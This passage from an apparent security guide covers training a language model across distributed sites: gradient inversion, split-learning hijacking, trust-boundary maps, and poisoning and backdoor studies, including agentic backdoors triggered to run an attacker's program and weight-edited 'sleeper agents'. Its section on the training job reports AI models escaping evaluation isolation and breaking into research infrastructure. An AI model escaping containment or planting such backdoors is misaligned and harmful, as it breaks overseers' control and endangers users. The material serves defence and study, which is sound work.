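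In Reddy's format, 32 values share one number that sets their scale. Random errors in the values did little harm, but errors in one in a million of the scales' bits ended the language model's run. With 4-bit updates, rounding errors also built up, and the server's copy of the model drifted apart from the sites' copies. The extra error grew from 1.8% after 40 rounds to 86% after 640. This problem disappeared when the server applied each update exactly as the sites would decode it.

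An attacker could ruin such an update by changing very few bits, so each update should carry a cryptographic check that covers both its scales and its values.

The newer methods also make a run harder to audit. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the result depends on which site reports first, so two honest runs on the same data can differ. Google's system records the order of events so that it can replay a run, and an auditor would need that record too. The synchronizer weights each site by the square of its reported token count, divided by its number of steps, so a site that falsely doubled its token count would get four times the weight. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronization with approximate mixing between sites, so there may be no common copy of the model to hash during training.

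### Split learning

A partner without large GPUs could run only a small part of the model. In split learning, the partner passes its records through the first few layers and sends the resulting activations, a list of numbers for each token, to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, calculates the loss and works backwards through those layers to get the gradient for the activations. It returns this gradient to the partner, which uses it to update its own layers.

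This does not keep a partner's records private when training a language model, because the server needs the actual next token at every position to calculate the loss, and those tokens are the records. To avoid sending them, the partner would have to use a U-shaped split, in which it keeps the first and last layers and the server runs only the middle ones.

The traffic grows with the amount of text. Suppose the firm's model uses 2,560 numbers per token between layers, at two bytes each. In a U-shaped split, activations and gradients cross at both cuts, which comes to about 10 kB per token in each direction, compared with about 2 bytes for the token itself. A partner's half a billion tokens would produce 5.1 TB each way, which would take more than 11 hours to transfer. The partner and the server also have to exchange messages within every step, so a slow or broken connection stops the work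 immediately.

A partner with little text and a very large model, however, sends less data with split learning than with federated learning. An 8 GB update is as large as the activations for about 780,000 tokens, so split learning sends less when each exchange covers fewer tokens than that.

### Handing the work to someone else

A clinic with no suitable computer could take part in federated learning by renting a machine to do its share of the training. Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call this delegated federated learning. They define it as learning in which someone other than the data's owner, called the executor, carries out a necessary part of the work, and the result still counts as the owner's contribution. The executor does all the training in full delegation, while the owner keeps some of it in partial delegation, which includes split learning.

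Delegation may defeat the purpose of choosing federated learning. If the clinic sends readable records to the executor, they leave the clinic, even though the other partners and the modelling server never see them. Encryption or an enclave (a protected area of a processor) can limit this exposure but adds overhead. In a test on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, with a model of only 13 parameters, Alkharsh and colleagues had the owner encrypt its records so that the executor could calculate on them without reading them. This increased the data the owner sent from 0.009 to 16 MiB and its peak memory use from under 8 to about 88 MiB.

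The executor may also skip or falsify the work, and signing its messages does not reveal this. Alkharsh and colleagues gave the executor a secret key to sign its messages. The signature check rejected all 24 alterations by an outsider but accepted all 180 forms of cheating by the executor itself, such as skipping part of the computation or reversing the gradient, because the executor held a valid key. Reusing old results cut the executor's computing time by a median of 56%, which would tempt a dishonest supplier.

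Of the 29 systems that Alkharsh and colleagues examined, only WW-FL showed that a result was current and came from the prescribed work, and also used those checks to decide whether to accept it. Even WW-FL had not been shown to run on the weak devices that would need to delegate.

### Whether local data stays private

In federated and split learning, data owners keep their files and share results computed from them. People often justify these methods by saying that the data never leaves its owner, but the receiver can sometimes recover data from the shared results.

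In the simplest case, where the batch has one record, an attacker can recover a layer's input from the update by division. Suppose the layer multiplies its input x by some weights and adds a bias. For any one output, the gradient for the weights is d × x, where d is the gradient for the bias. If the input is (3, 5) and d is 0.2, the update contains (0.6, 1.0) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias. Anyone who sees the update can divide the first by the second to get (3, 5). With several records in the batch, the update contains only the sum of their gradients, so the attacker has to do more work.

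*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed how to recover training examples from the gradient of a whole network, an attack known as gradient inversion. The attacker starts with a random image and a guessed label, calculates their gradient, and compares it with the real one. The attacker then adjusts the image and label to bring the two gradients closer, and repeats this until they match. The method recovered images almost pixel for pixel, but only from batches of up to eight.

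Text was harder to recover until attackers used the fact that a language model has a fixed list of tokens. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix, every row of the gradient is a weighted sum of those inputs. If the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions, these sums cover only part of the available space, and the attacker can test every token in the vocabulary and keep those that fall within that part. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) used this to recover entire batches of up to 128 short texts, almost perfectly, from models that included the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. The attacking server follows the protocol and only examines what it receives.

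The firm's partners would be safer than the victims in those tests. Each would train on about 2.5 million tokens between exchanges, far more than the layers' 2,560 dimensions, so the sums would cover the whole space. Every token would then pass the test, and the attacker would learn nothing. A partner that trained on a few short letters and reported after each step would have no such protection. Because the protection depends on the number of tokens behind an update, each partner should set a minimum itself rather than leave it to the server.

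But a large batch does not protect against a dishonest server. *Decepticons* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which the server sends out a model with parameters chosen to make the updates reveal more text. The attack worked with larger batches and long passages. The partners can catch a server that sends one of them a different model by comparing hashes of the models they receive, but this check fails if the server sends everyone the same altered model.

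### How a server can hijack split learning

In split learning, the server controls the partner's layers even more directly, because the gradients it returns determine how those layers change. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2021), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, exploited this in the feature-space hijacking attack. The attack needs some public data of the same general kind as the private data, such as photographs of other people's faces.

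The server uses the public pictures to train an encoder, which turns pictures into activations, and a decoder, which turns those activations back into pictures. It also trains a discriminator to tell the encoder's activations from the partner's. The server sends the partner gradients that make the partner's activations harder to tell apart from the encoder's, instead of gradients for the agreed task. The partner's layers gradually learn to imitate the encoder, and the server can then run the partner's activations through the decoder to recover the private pictures.

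Pasquini and colleagues recovered recognisable digits and faces this way. The attack also destroys the model's integrity, because the partner's layers are no longer being trained for the task the partner agreed to.

One defence, *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022), has the partner occasionally send a batch with false labels. An honest server should return noticeably different gradients for that batch, while a hijacker that ignores the labels will not. This only works if the server receives labels, so it doesn't fit the U-shaped split that the firm would need. In that split, the partner calculates the loss itself and can check whether it falls as expected, but a server that trains properly on some batches and attacks on others might still go undetected.

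Those experiments used small images. With a language model, the server may be able to recover the text without hijacking anything. If it knows the parameters of the partner's first layers, it can try each possible first token, see which one produces the activations it received, and then do the same for the next token. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from the internal activations of several large language models with nearly perfect accuracy. They studied finished models in use, but the same reasoning applies to training. A firm that supplies the partners with their starting layers knows those parameters when training begins.

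Withholding the labels from the executor doesn't always keep them private either. Alkharsh and colleagues trained a small network to recognise 12 activities, such as walking, from motion sensors, using a U-shaped split so that the executor never received the training labels. The executor trained a simple classifier on 72 labelled examples of its own and applied it to the gradients that crossed the cut. The classifier identified the activity with an average accuracy of 91.7% across the activities, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The network itself reached only 40.5% accuracy on new data.

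The same researchers found a leak in a design that encrypted the records and the target, a heart rate, but gave the executor the prediction error in readable form. The model started with all its parameters at zero, so its first prediction was zero and the first error was the heart rate with a minus sign. Keeping the error encrypted as well removed this leak.

### Defences and their cost

Differential privacy is the best-known general defence. It adds random noise so that including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of any particular result only slightly, and it sets a numerical limit on that change. NVIDIA's toolkit let each site clip its changes to a fixed range, add noise, and send only the larger ones. The manual reports a trade-off between privacy and the quality of the model. Zhu, Liu and Han likewise found that noise stopped their attack only when there was enough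 of it to hurt accuracy.

The noise also has to be added in the right place. Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, tested the hijacking attack on partners that used a differentially private optimizer for their own layers, and it still reconstructed their data with low error. The optimizer adds noise to the parameter updates, but the partner still sends activations from individual records.

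Compression also removes information, and dropping a fifth or more of the gradient was enough to defeat the 2019 attack. But it is a poor substitute for a privacy guarantee, in part because some methods send the missing information later. In Covenant-72B's method, for example, participants include much of what they leave out of one update in later ones. Secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of all the updates to the server, is more promising for federated learning, although it also makes a malicious update harder to detect.

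### Which arrangement to choose

| Arrangement | Data it suits | Connection | What the data holder must run | Who must be trusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cluster | Data that may leave its owner | One upload | Nothing | The cloud provider, with everything |
| Federated learning | Sensitive data in large amounts at each site | Fast, or rare and compressed updates | The whole model | The server, not to probe updates; the sites, to train honestly |
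| Split learning | Data whose partial exposure is acceptable | Steady, used in every step | A few layers | The server, not to invert activations or send false gradients |
| Distant data centres | Data that may go to several providers | A few gigabits a second, or less with compression | Nothing, if the firm rents every site | Every site's operator, and whoever runs the synchronizer |
| Delegated federated learning | Data that its owner may show to one chosen executor, or can encrypt | Enough for records or activations | Little or nothing | The executor, to keep the data private and do the work |

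One cluster is the best place for the invented firm to train on the web text and any records that partners may lawfully share. The firm doesn't need distant sites as long as it can rent 64 GPUs in one place. Split learning would be a poor choice for the hospital because it exposes activations that a server could turn back into text.

After the cluster has trained the general model, a short federated stage could train it further on the hospital's records. NVIDIA similarly describes federated learning as a way to adapt an existing model to a particular use. Twenty exchanges over the firm's gigabit line would take about 14 hours, counting both directions, compared with six days for 200. The hospital would still need two large GPUs, and it should insist that each update be computed from a minimum number of tokens and protected by differential privacy.

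## Marking the trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data, code or control passes from one party's authority to another's. Records cross one when a hospital uploads them to the firm's storage. Less obviously, a checkpoint crosses one when a restarted training run reloads it from the provider's disks. The firm should map these points before it rents anything, because it can't add some checks later, such as a hash of the original file.

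### Drawing the map

A spreadsheet is enough. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every store, machine, account and link. A store is any place that holds data or code, including the registry that supplies software packages. An account is any identity that can log in, whether a person or a program uses it. A link is any route along which data, code or commands travel.
2. Next to each entry, write who can change it. Include anyone who could grant themselves permission, such as an administrator.
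3. Write what the receiver checks before using what arrives. The honest answer is often "nothing".
4. Write what an attacker could change there, from a few records to the whole model.
5. Mark a boundary wherever authority changes hands, for example where one party runs software on a machine that another party owns.

Dang and colleagues count the rules for combining updates, the identities of participants and the audit logs among the assets to protect, along with the more obvious data and parameters. In the firm's run, the rule for averaging gradients may be one line in a settings file, and anyone who can edit that line could make the server discard the gradients from 63 of the 64 GPUs. The list of approved hashes is just as sensitive, because an attacker who can change both a file and its recorded hash leaves no mismatch to find.

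The training job's account, two of the firm's engineers and the provider's storage staff can all write to the checkpoint store, for example. After a crash, the training program typically loads the newest file and checks little more than whether the parameters have the expected names and sizes, so someone who replaced that file could change the whole model. The provider controls the disks and the firm controls the modelling server, so the checkpoint crosses a trust boundary each time the server saves or reloads it. To guard against a replaced file, the server can compute a hash of each checkpoint before saving it, store the hash where the provider has no access, and refuse to load a checkpoint that doesn't match.

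Entries that have no check and give control of the whole model deserve attention first. The map also needs updating during the run, because new links, and new people who can write to them, appear when engineers switch to a new data loader or a replacement machine copies its data from a neighbour instead of from storage.

### Who could change the firm's model

The table applies these questions to the central version of the run, in which the partners upload their records and the 64 rented GPUs train on all of them. The third column gives the check a typical set-up includes by default.

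| Attacker | Where they can write | Usual check | What they could change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of a listed website | The pages at their addresses | The connection confirms the domain name, which the attacker owns | The text the model learns from |
| Partner site | Its upload folder | A login, and perhaps a check of the file format | Its 0.5% of the training tokens |
| Another tenant (a customer on the same equipment) | Nothing, unless the provider's isolation fails | The isolation itself | Whatever the machine they reach holds, such as batches or gradients |
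| Cloud operator | The rented machines, disks and network | Usually none | Batches, every gradient and stored checkpoints |
| Insider at the firm | Whatever their account reaches | Review by a colleague, if the firm requires it | Code, settings, data, and possibly the records that would expose the change |
| Software supplier | The next version of a library or driver | A signature showing that the file came from the supplier | The training code on every machine that installs it |

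The website owner has the least power here but may need the least money to attack. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which US security agencies wrote with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that it can cost as little as $60 to control enough web addresses to poison a large dataset.

The firm's own modelling server only partly protects it from the cloud operator. The operator cannot edit the parameters on that server, but every gradient the server averages comes from the operator's machines. If all 64 gradients are false, the average is false too, and comparing them with one another may not reveal the problem. The firm needs evidence from outside the rented cluster, such as the results of a few steps it recomputes itself.

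How much the firm should worry about other tenants depends on the provider. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports security tests of 32 clusters at 25 providers, some of which let one customer reach another's data.

Insiders are hard to guard against because the firm has to give them access. An engineer may have good reasons to edit the address list, the mix of sources or the random seed. The firm can at least separate the roles, so that whoever can change the training code cannot also change the log of approved hashes. This will be awkward with a team of three, and the firm may have to give control of the log to someone outside the project.

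Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control, which helps check that the table is complete. Website owners and partners control training data. The cloud operator, or a tenant who breaks in, could gain control of the model's parameters. Insiders and software suppliers may control source code, which in this taxonomy includes third-party libraries and the random number generator. A firm that trains a language model could easily miss source code control, because it is listed for predictive systems, such as image classifiers, but not for generative ones. For generative systems, the taxonomy covers outside software under supply chains instead.

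### How federated and split training move the boundaries

Suppose the firm trains centrally on the web text and then uses one of the other arrangements for the partners' records. The attackers are the same in this second stage, but most of them gain or lose something.

| Attacker | Federated training | Split training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of a listed website | Can affect only the earlier stage | Can affect only the earlier stage |
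| Partner site | Can send a false update for every parameter | Controls the first and last layers, and sends values that steer the middle ones |
| Another tenant | Matters only where a partner or the firm rents shared machines | Matters if the firm rents shared machines for the middle layers |
| Cloud operator | Has no role if the partners and the firm use their own machines | Controls the middle layers if the firm rents machines for them |
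| Insider | Partners' staff can alter updates as well as records | Partners' staff can alter their own layers |
| Software supplier | Can reach 20 more installations, which the firm may be unable to inspect | The same, although each partner runs a smaller part of the model |

The partner's row changes most. In the central run, a dishonest partner can add bad records, but the firm can read all of them. In federated training, the partner sends numerical model updates that nobody can read, and it gains what Vassilev and colleagues call model control. Split training goes further, because the trust boundary runs through the model itself and the firm never sees how the partner computes its part.

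A partner also needs its own map, which treats the firm as a potential attacker. A dishonest modelling server could probe a hospital's updates for private text or, in split training, return false gradients. The firm's map would not show either danger because it lists only threats to the firm.

The number of crossings also grows. In the central run, 20 partners upload once each, and the firm can examine the files for as long as it likes. A federated stage with 20 exchanges has 800 crossings (20 partners × 20 exchanges × 2 directions). In the U-shaped split, activations and gradients each cross two cuts, so each step takes four messages. At one million tokens per step, the partners' 10 billion tokens would take 10,000 steps and 40,000 messages.

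Software has to check this many messages. It should confirm who sent each one, which step it belongs to, and whether its size and values are plausible. The step number is necessary because an attacker could record a genuine update and send it again later. Dang and colleagues list such replays among the risks of training in which machines don't wait for one another.

### What the cloud contract leaves uncovered

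Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under a "shared responsibility model". The provider usually secures the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that keeps customers separate from one another. The customer secures its data, its accounts and whatever it installs. The split depends on the service. A firm that rents bare machines manages its own operating system, while one that buys a managed training service leaves the operating system, and often the training software, to the provider.

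Several integrity duties usually fall to neither the provider nor the customer unless someone assigns them. A provider may promise that a GPU will be available, and refund part of the price if it isn't, but it doesn't normally promise that every gradient is correct, and few customers recompute gradients to check. Similarly, the provider's storage checksums can detect a failing disk, but they won't reveal that someone with a stolen password has replaced a checkpoint, because the new file has a valid checksum too.

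The firm can log what its own accounts do, but it may have no record of what the provider's administrators did on the underlying systems. Rented machines often come with drivers and training libraries preinstalled, and each side may assume that the other has checked them. The provider normally wipes the disks after the rental ends, so any logs that the firm hasn't copied will be gone if a problem comes to light a month later.

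*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, issued in March 2026 by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries, warns that unclear responsibilities can leave gaps of this kind. It suggests setting out responsibilities in the contract, along with rights to audit the provider, service continuity requirements and limits on what the provider may do with the customer's data. It also advises customers to make sure suppliers report security incidents as soon as they discover them.

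These terms would help, but a customer spending $5,000 to $18,000 has little power to negotiate them. The largest customers can demand more. According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier labs take whole physical machines and generally give the operator only read access to the systems on them. Even then, the hardware is in the operator's building. An audit right is also limited because an auditor can examine the provider's procedures without learning whether a particular gradient was correct.

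The hypothetical firm will probably have to accept standard terms and provide any protections they leave out. It can install a software image it has approved, copy logs off the rented machines during the run, and verify every checkpoint before loading it. It should also write down who will do each of these jobs, since its own engineers can overlook one as easily as a provider can.

### The training job as a threat

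The training job needs its own row in the table of attackers because it holds working credentials for the firm's data and storage. In ordinary pretraining, the program only calculates with the model's output and never acts on it. But in reinforcement learning, a later stage, developers reward the model for completing tasks and often let it run code. The job may then contain a capable model that tries any available way to complete its tasks.

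In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal security evaluations escaped their isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The report traces earlier unauthorised activity to training runs in May and June. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose models were responsible. The disclosure reports access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

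OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of programs that run model-written code and added network controls so that one compromised program cannot by itself open a path to the internet or other internal networks. The firm can apply the same principle with little effort. Its training job should be able to read the packed data and add new checkpoints, but not overwrite old ones, reach the hash log or connect to the internet. If the firm later adds reinforcement learning, any code the model writes should run on separate machines that hold none of the job's credentials.

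A plain 4-billion-parameter language model is very unlikely to attack anyone, but these limits also protect against ordinary mistakes and malicious libraries. The leftover command that erased StarCoder's checkpoints worked only because the script had permission to delete them.

The incident also matters to anyone who downloads from a public host. Hugging Face's finding is reassuring, but it reflects only what the company knew by 16 July. A firm that had recorded a dataset's hash before the intrusion could check for itself by downloading the same version again and comparing the hashes.

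### Official guidance and law

The most specific official advice on training data comes from NSA and its partner agencies. They recommend that an organisation sign a dataset when receiving it, and that anyone who later changes the data sign the new version. A digital signature combines a file's hash with a secret key, so an attacker who replaces both the file and its hash can't produce a valid signature without the key. The agencies also recommend keeping the data in a signed database that allows additions but no undetected changes. Software should verify the database's certificate when a training run opens the database. If the check fails, the organisation should stop training and audit the whole database.

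The firm has no good reason to skip this check. Hashing its 200 GB of data at 1 GB per second would take 200 seconds, and the run lasts two days.

NSA also advises organisations that can't properly vet web-crawled data not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. This recommendation is much harder to follow, because nine tenths of the firm's tokens come from the web, and 90 billion tokens are too many for anyone to read. The firm has to decide how much automated filtering and sampling counts as proper vetting, and the agencies describe filtering at this scale as best-effort. As a more practical first step, NCSC-NZ suggests keeping outside data on an isolated system and moving it to internal systems only after testing.

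Both documents mainly cover data, models and suppliers. They give much less guidance on proving that a cloud provider carried out the training it was paid for, although NSA recommends enclaves for processing data. NCSC-NZ recommends signed drivers and firmware, and separate management networks with their own logins and logs. These measures make it harder for an outsider to take over a machine but do little against an operator who controls the keys.

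The guidance is voluntary for the firm, and the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues states that it sets no legal standard. According to the taxonomy, many defences against attacks on machine learning have no mathematical guarantee and may fail against new methods. NIST may publish more detailed controls, as its January 2026 draft outline includes a set for AI developers among its planned publications (NIST, 2026).

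Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but it applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must give these systems an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data or of pre-trained components. The article doesn't prescribe particular tools, such as hashes or replay audits.

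These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

A general language model isn't a high-risk system in itself, so Article 15 would matter to the firm mainly if a customer built the model into one. That customer would need to show how it dealt with the risk of a poisoned component, perhaps years after the training run. The firm should therefore archive its trust map, hashes and access logs with the model, because it won't be able to recreate them later.

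## Taking in data, models and code from outside

Strangers made much of what goes into the invented firm's training run, including the web pages, the software packages and any pretrained model the firm builds on. Someone who tampers with this material before it arrives can affect the training run without breaking into the firm or its cloud provider.

### Pages that change after someone lists them

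Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses, usually with a caption or label for each. The people who compile them leave out the content because storing it would cost too much, or because privacy or copyright rules prevent them from including it. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset has to download the content from every address, sometimes years after the list was compiled.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this delay. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes the content at an address after the compiler has looked at it, so the trainer receives something the compiler never saw. One way to do this is to buy a lapsed domain name, as in the earlier example, and so gain control of every address on it.

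To measure the danger, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets in 2022 and counted the pictures on expired domains that a registrar was offering for sale. With $1,000, an attacker could have taken over between 0.02% and 0.79% of the pictures, depending on the dataset. Older lists were easier targets because more of their domains had expired. For $60, the figure NSA gives in its warning, an attacker could have taken over about 40,000 (0.01%) of the roughly 400 million captioned pictures listed in LAION-400M.

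The captions are part of the list, so the attacker can replace the pictures but not the captions. Even so, when Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result, the attack succeeded 60% of the time.

They found no sign that anyone had used the method, and they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. This is only mildly reassuring, because hardly any of these datasets had a check that could have revealed such an attack.

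After Carlini and colleagues warned the ten dataset maintainers, six adopted integrity checks, in which the maintainer publishes a hash of each item and the download program rejects anything that doesn't match. The researchers also supplied a patch that let the most popular download program perform these checks.

Hashes suit pictures better than web text. Even a picture fails the check if the site has resized or recompressed it, and a web page can fail because of a new date or advertisement. A strict check might therefore reject much of a text dataset. The firm's list has no hashes anyway. The firm could instead look for the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and use copies from around when the list was made.

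### Edits timed to catch a snapshot

An archived copy does not change, which rules out split-view poisoning, but it preserves anything that was wrong when it was copied. Wikipedia, for example, regularly publishes a snapshot of its articles. Its editors reverse vandalism within a few minutes on average, so an attacker who made changes at random times would rarely get one into a snapshot.

But the copying program went through the articles in a predictable order. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attacker could work out to the minute when it would reach a particular article. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits the article just before that moment. The snapshot keeps the change even if an editor reverses it five minutes later.

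Copying the articles in random order would remove most of this advantage. If the copying took one day, an edit that lasted five minutes would have a 5 in 1,440 chance (about 0.35%) of being copied. An attacker would need almost 300 such edits for each success, which editors would probably notice. Wikipedia could also hold back recent edits and drop any that a trusted moderator reverses.

The firm cannot control how Wikipedia makes its snapshots, but it can compare two successive ones and keep only the text that appears in both. This would exclude the newest material, and it would not remove false statements that no editor had noticed.

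### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker can also add text to other people's web pages by posting comments. Most of these comments will never reach a model, because the crawler misses them or a filter removes the page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many would get through. They used saved pages from Common Crawl rather than live sites, replaced the real comments with their own, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters that developers of open models use.

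Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment system. The extraction program kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters then let through 5.5% of the pages that still contained one:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So an attacker who tried pages at random would succeed on about 0.13% of them. Some comment systems require an account or have moderators, so the true rate may be lower.

The filters removed most of the pages, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. When the pages kept their original comments, 7.2% passed, which Graf and colleagues found was not significantly different from the rate for the poisoned pages. These filters look for faults such as repetition, the wrong language or poor writing, and a well-written lie has none of them. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on a page, but they were useless to an attacker because the text that the crawler extracts doesn't include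 their content.

### How few documents it takes

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. These documents were meant to teach the model a crude behaviour, writing gibberish when a trigger appeared.

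The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, but failed with 100. Souly and colleagues judged success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing between at each position. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

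Gibberish would embarrass the firm, but users would notice it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a more dangerous attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a backdoor in models that later became agents, which act for a user by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. Their largest model, like the firm's, had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. The poison made up 0.1% of that text (100 million tokens, or about 500,000 short documents).

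Every model then went through the usual later stages of training on clean data: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, preference training to favour the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning. The table gives the success rates after all three stages. One trigger was a kind of ordinary text that a user might happen to type, and the other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

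| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 92.7% figure, which counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. This makes sense from the attacker's point of view, since a widely used agent will encounter the trigger many times. The 50.9% figure better describes the risk each time a user's request contains the trigger. It is an average of three training runs, whose rates ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%.

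Successes also clustered on particular prompts. If the rare trigger had worked 1.8% of the time on every prompt, around 40% of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. Someone who tests for a backdoor with only a few prompts, even using the right trigger, could easily miss it.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on common benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Testing immediately after pretraining would also have understated the danger, because the any-of-32 rate for the ordinary trigger was 30.2% then and rose to 92.0% after clean fine-tuning taught the model to work as an agent.

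### Count or share

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training set, which made large models look safer. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 100 million poisoned tokens for the firm's run but almost 6 billion for the main stage of Olmo 3. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the larger run is no harder to poison.

The next table compares the two studies. The results from Hu and colleagues are for the rare trigger and a single training run at each dose, so they don't match the averages above.

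| Study | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of training data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4%, any of 32 attempts |
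| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | About 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8%, any of 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0%, any of 32 attempts |

Only the experiments by Souly and colleagues can separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the data, because the researchers varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents the same. The attack worked equally well even when the share fell by a factor of more than 20. The same pattern appeared when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of updates that include poison before it learns the behaviour. Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of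 it may do little to counteract those updates.

Hu and colleagues used 100 billion tokens in every run, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data rose and fell together. Their results do show that no fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for every attack. Their smallest poisoned set had slightly more tokens than the 250 gibberish documents, but the attack barely worked. Running a particular command is harder to learn than writing nonsense, and their backdoor also had to survive three further stages of training. The difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is probably noise, as they acknowledge.

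The number of poisoned documents is therefore the better measure for planning, and the firm shouldn't expect a bigger dataset to protect it. The number also makes it easier to judge which attackers could carry out the attack. At the 0.13% rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, getting 250 documents into the training data through comments would mean trying about 190,000 web pages, which automated software could do. Getting 500,000 in would take about 385 million pages. However, each of the firm's 20 partners supplies about 500 million tokens, five times the largest dose in the table, so a dishonest partner could carry out the stronger attack without using the web.

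### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

The results from Hu and colleagues seem to contradict those in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), in which Sanderson, Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (2%) gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to almost zero in all four models tested, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

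The most likely explanation is that the clean training discouraged the behavior behind one backdoor but was unrelated to the other. Both teams took their preference data from the same public collection, in which the better answer is the safer one. Training on that data directly discourages complying with harmful requests. The data contains little about which command to type into a terminal, and in the 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues, the success rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3% during preference training. The stage of the poisoning may also matter, but neither study tested the same backdoor at both stages.

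Sanderson and colleagues also found that clean preference training switched the backdoor off without removing it. They tested a method in which a second model, the reward model, learns from people's preferences and scores the answers. Poisoning 5% of the preference data failed when the fine-tuning data was clean, but the backdoor came back when they poisoned both. A firm that tested the two datasets separately would have concluded that each was harmless. With a simpler method that has no reward model, poisoning the preference data alone could work, but the attack needed less poisoned preference data if the fine-tuning data was also poisoned.

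Studies differ on how model size affects poisoning. Graf and colleagues poisoned pretraining data with claims that favoured one company over its rival. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect after clean fine-tuning, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. But in experiments by Hu and colleagues, larger models were more vulnerable. The firm can't assume that later training will remove the effects of poisoned data, so it should test for known kinds of poison again after each stage.

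### Starting from someone else's model

The firm trains from scratch, but many developers save money by downloading a trained model and adapting it, and they inherit whatever its maker put in. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that a poisoned checkpoint, like a poisoned dataset, can make a coding agent run an attacker's program.

Planting such a backdoor doesn't require training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant one in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the method, called Lazarus, makes the agent carry out an attacker's command. Microsoft had not seen anyone use it in practice, according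 to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026). Microsoft also found that the most capable AI agents could spot the unusual edits.

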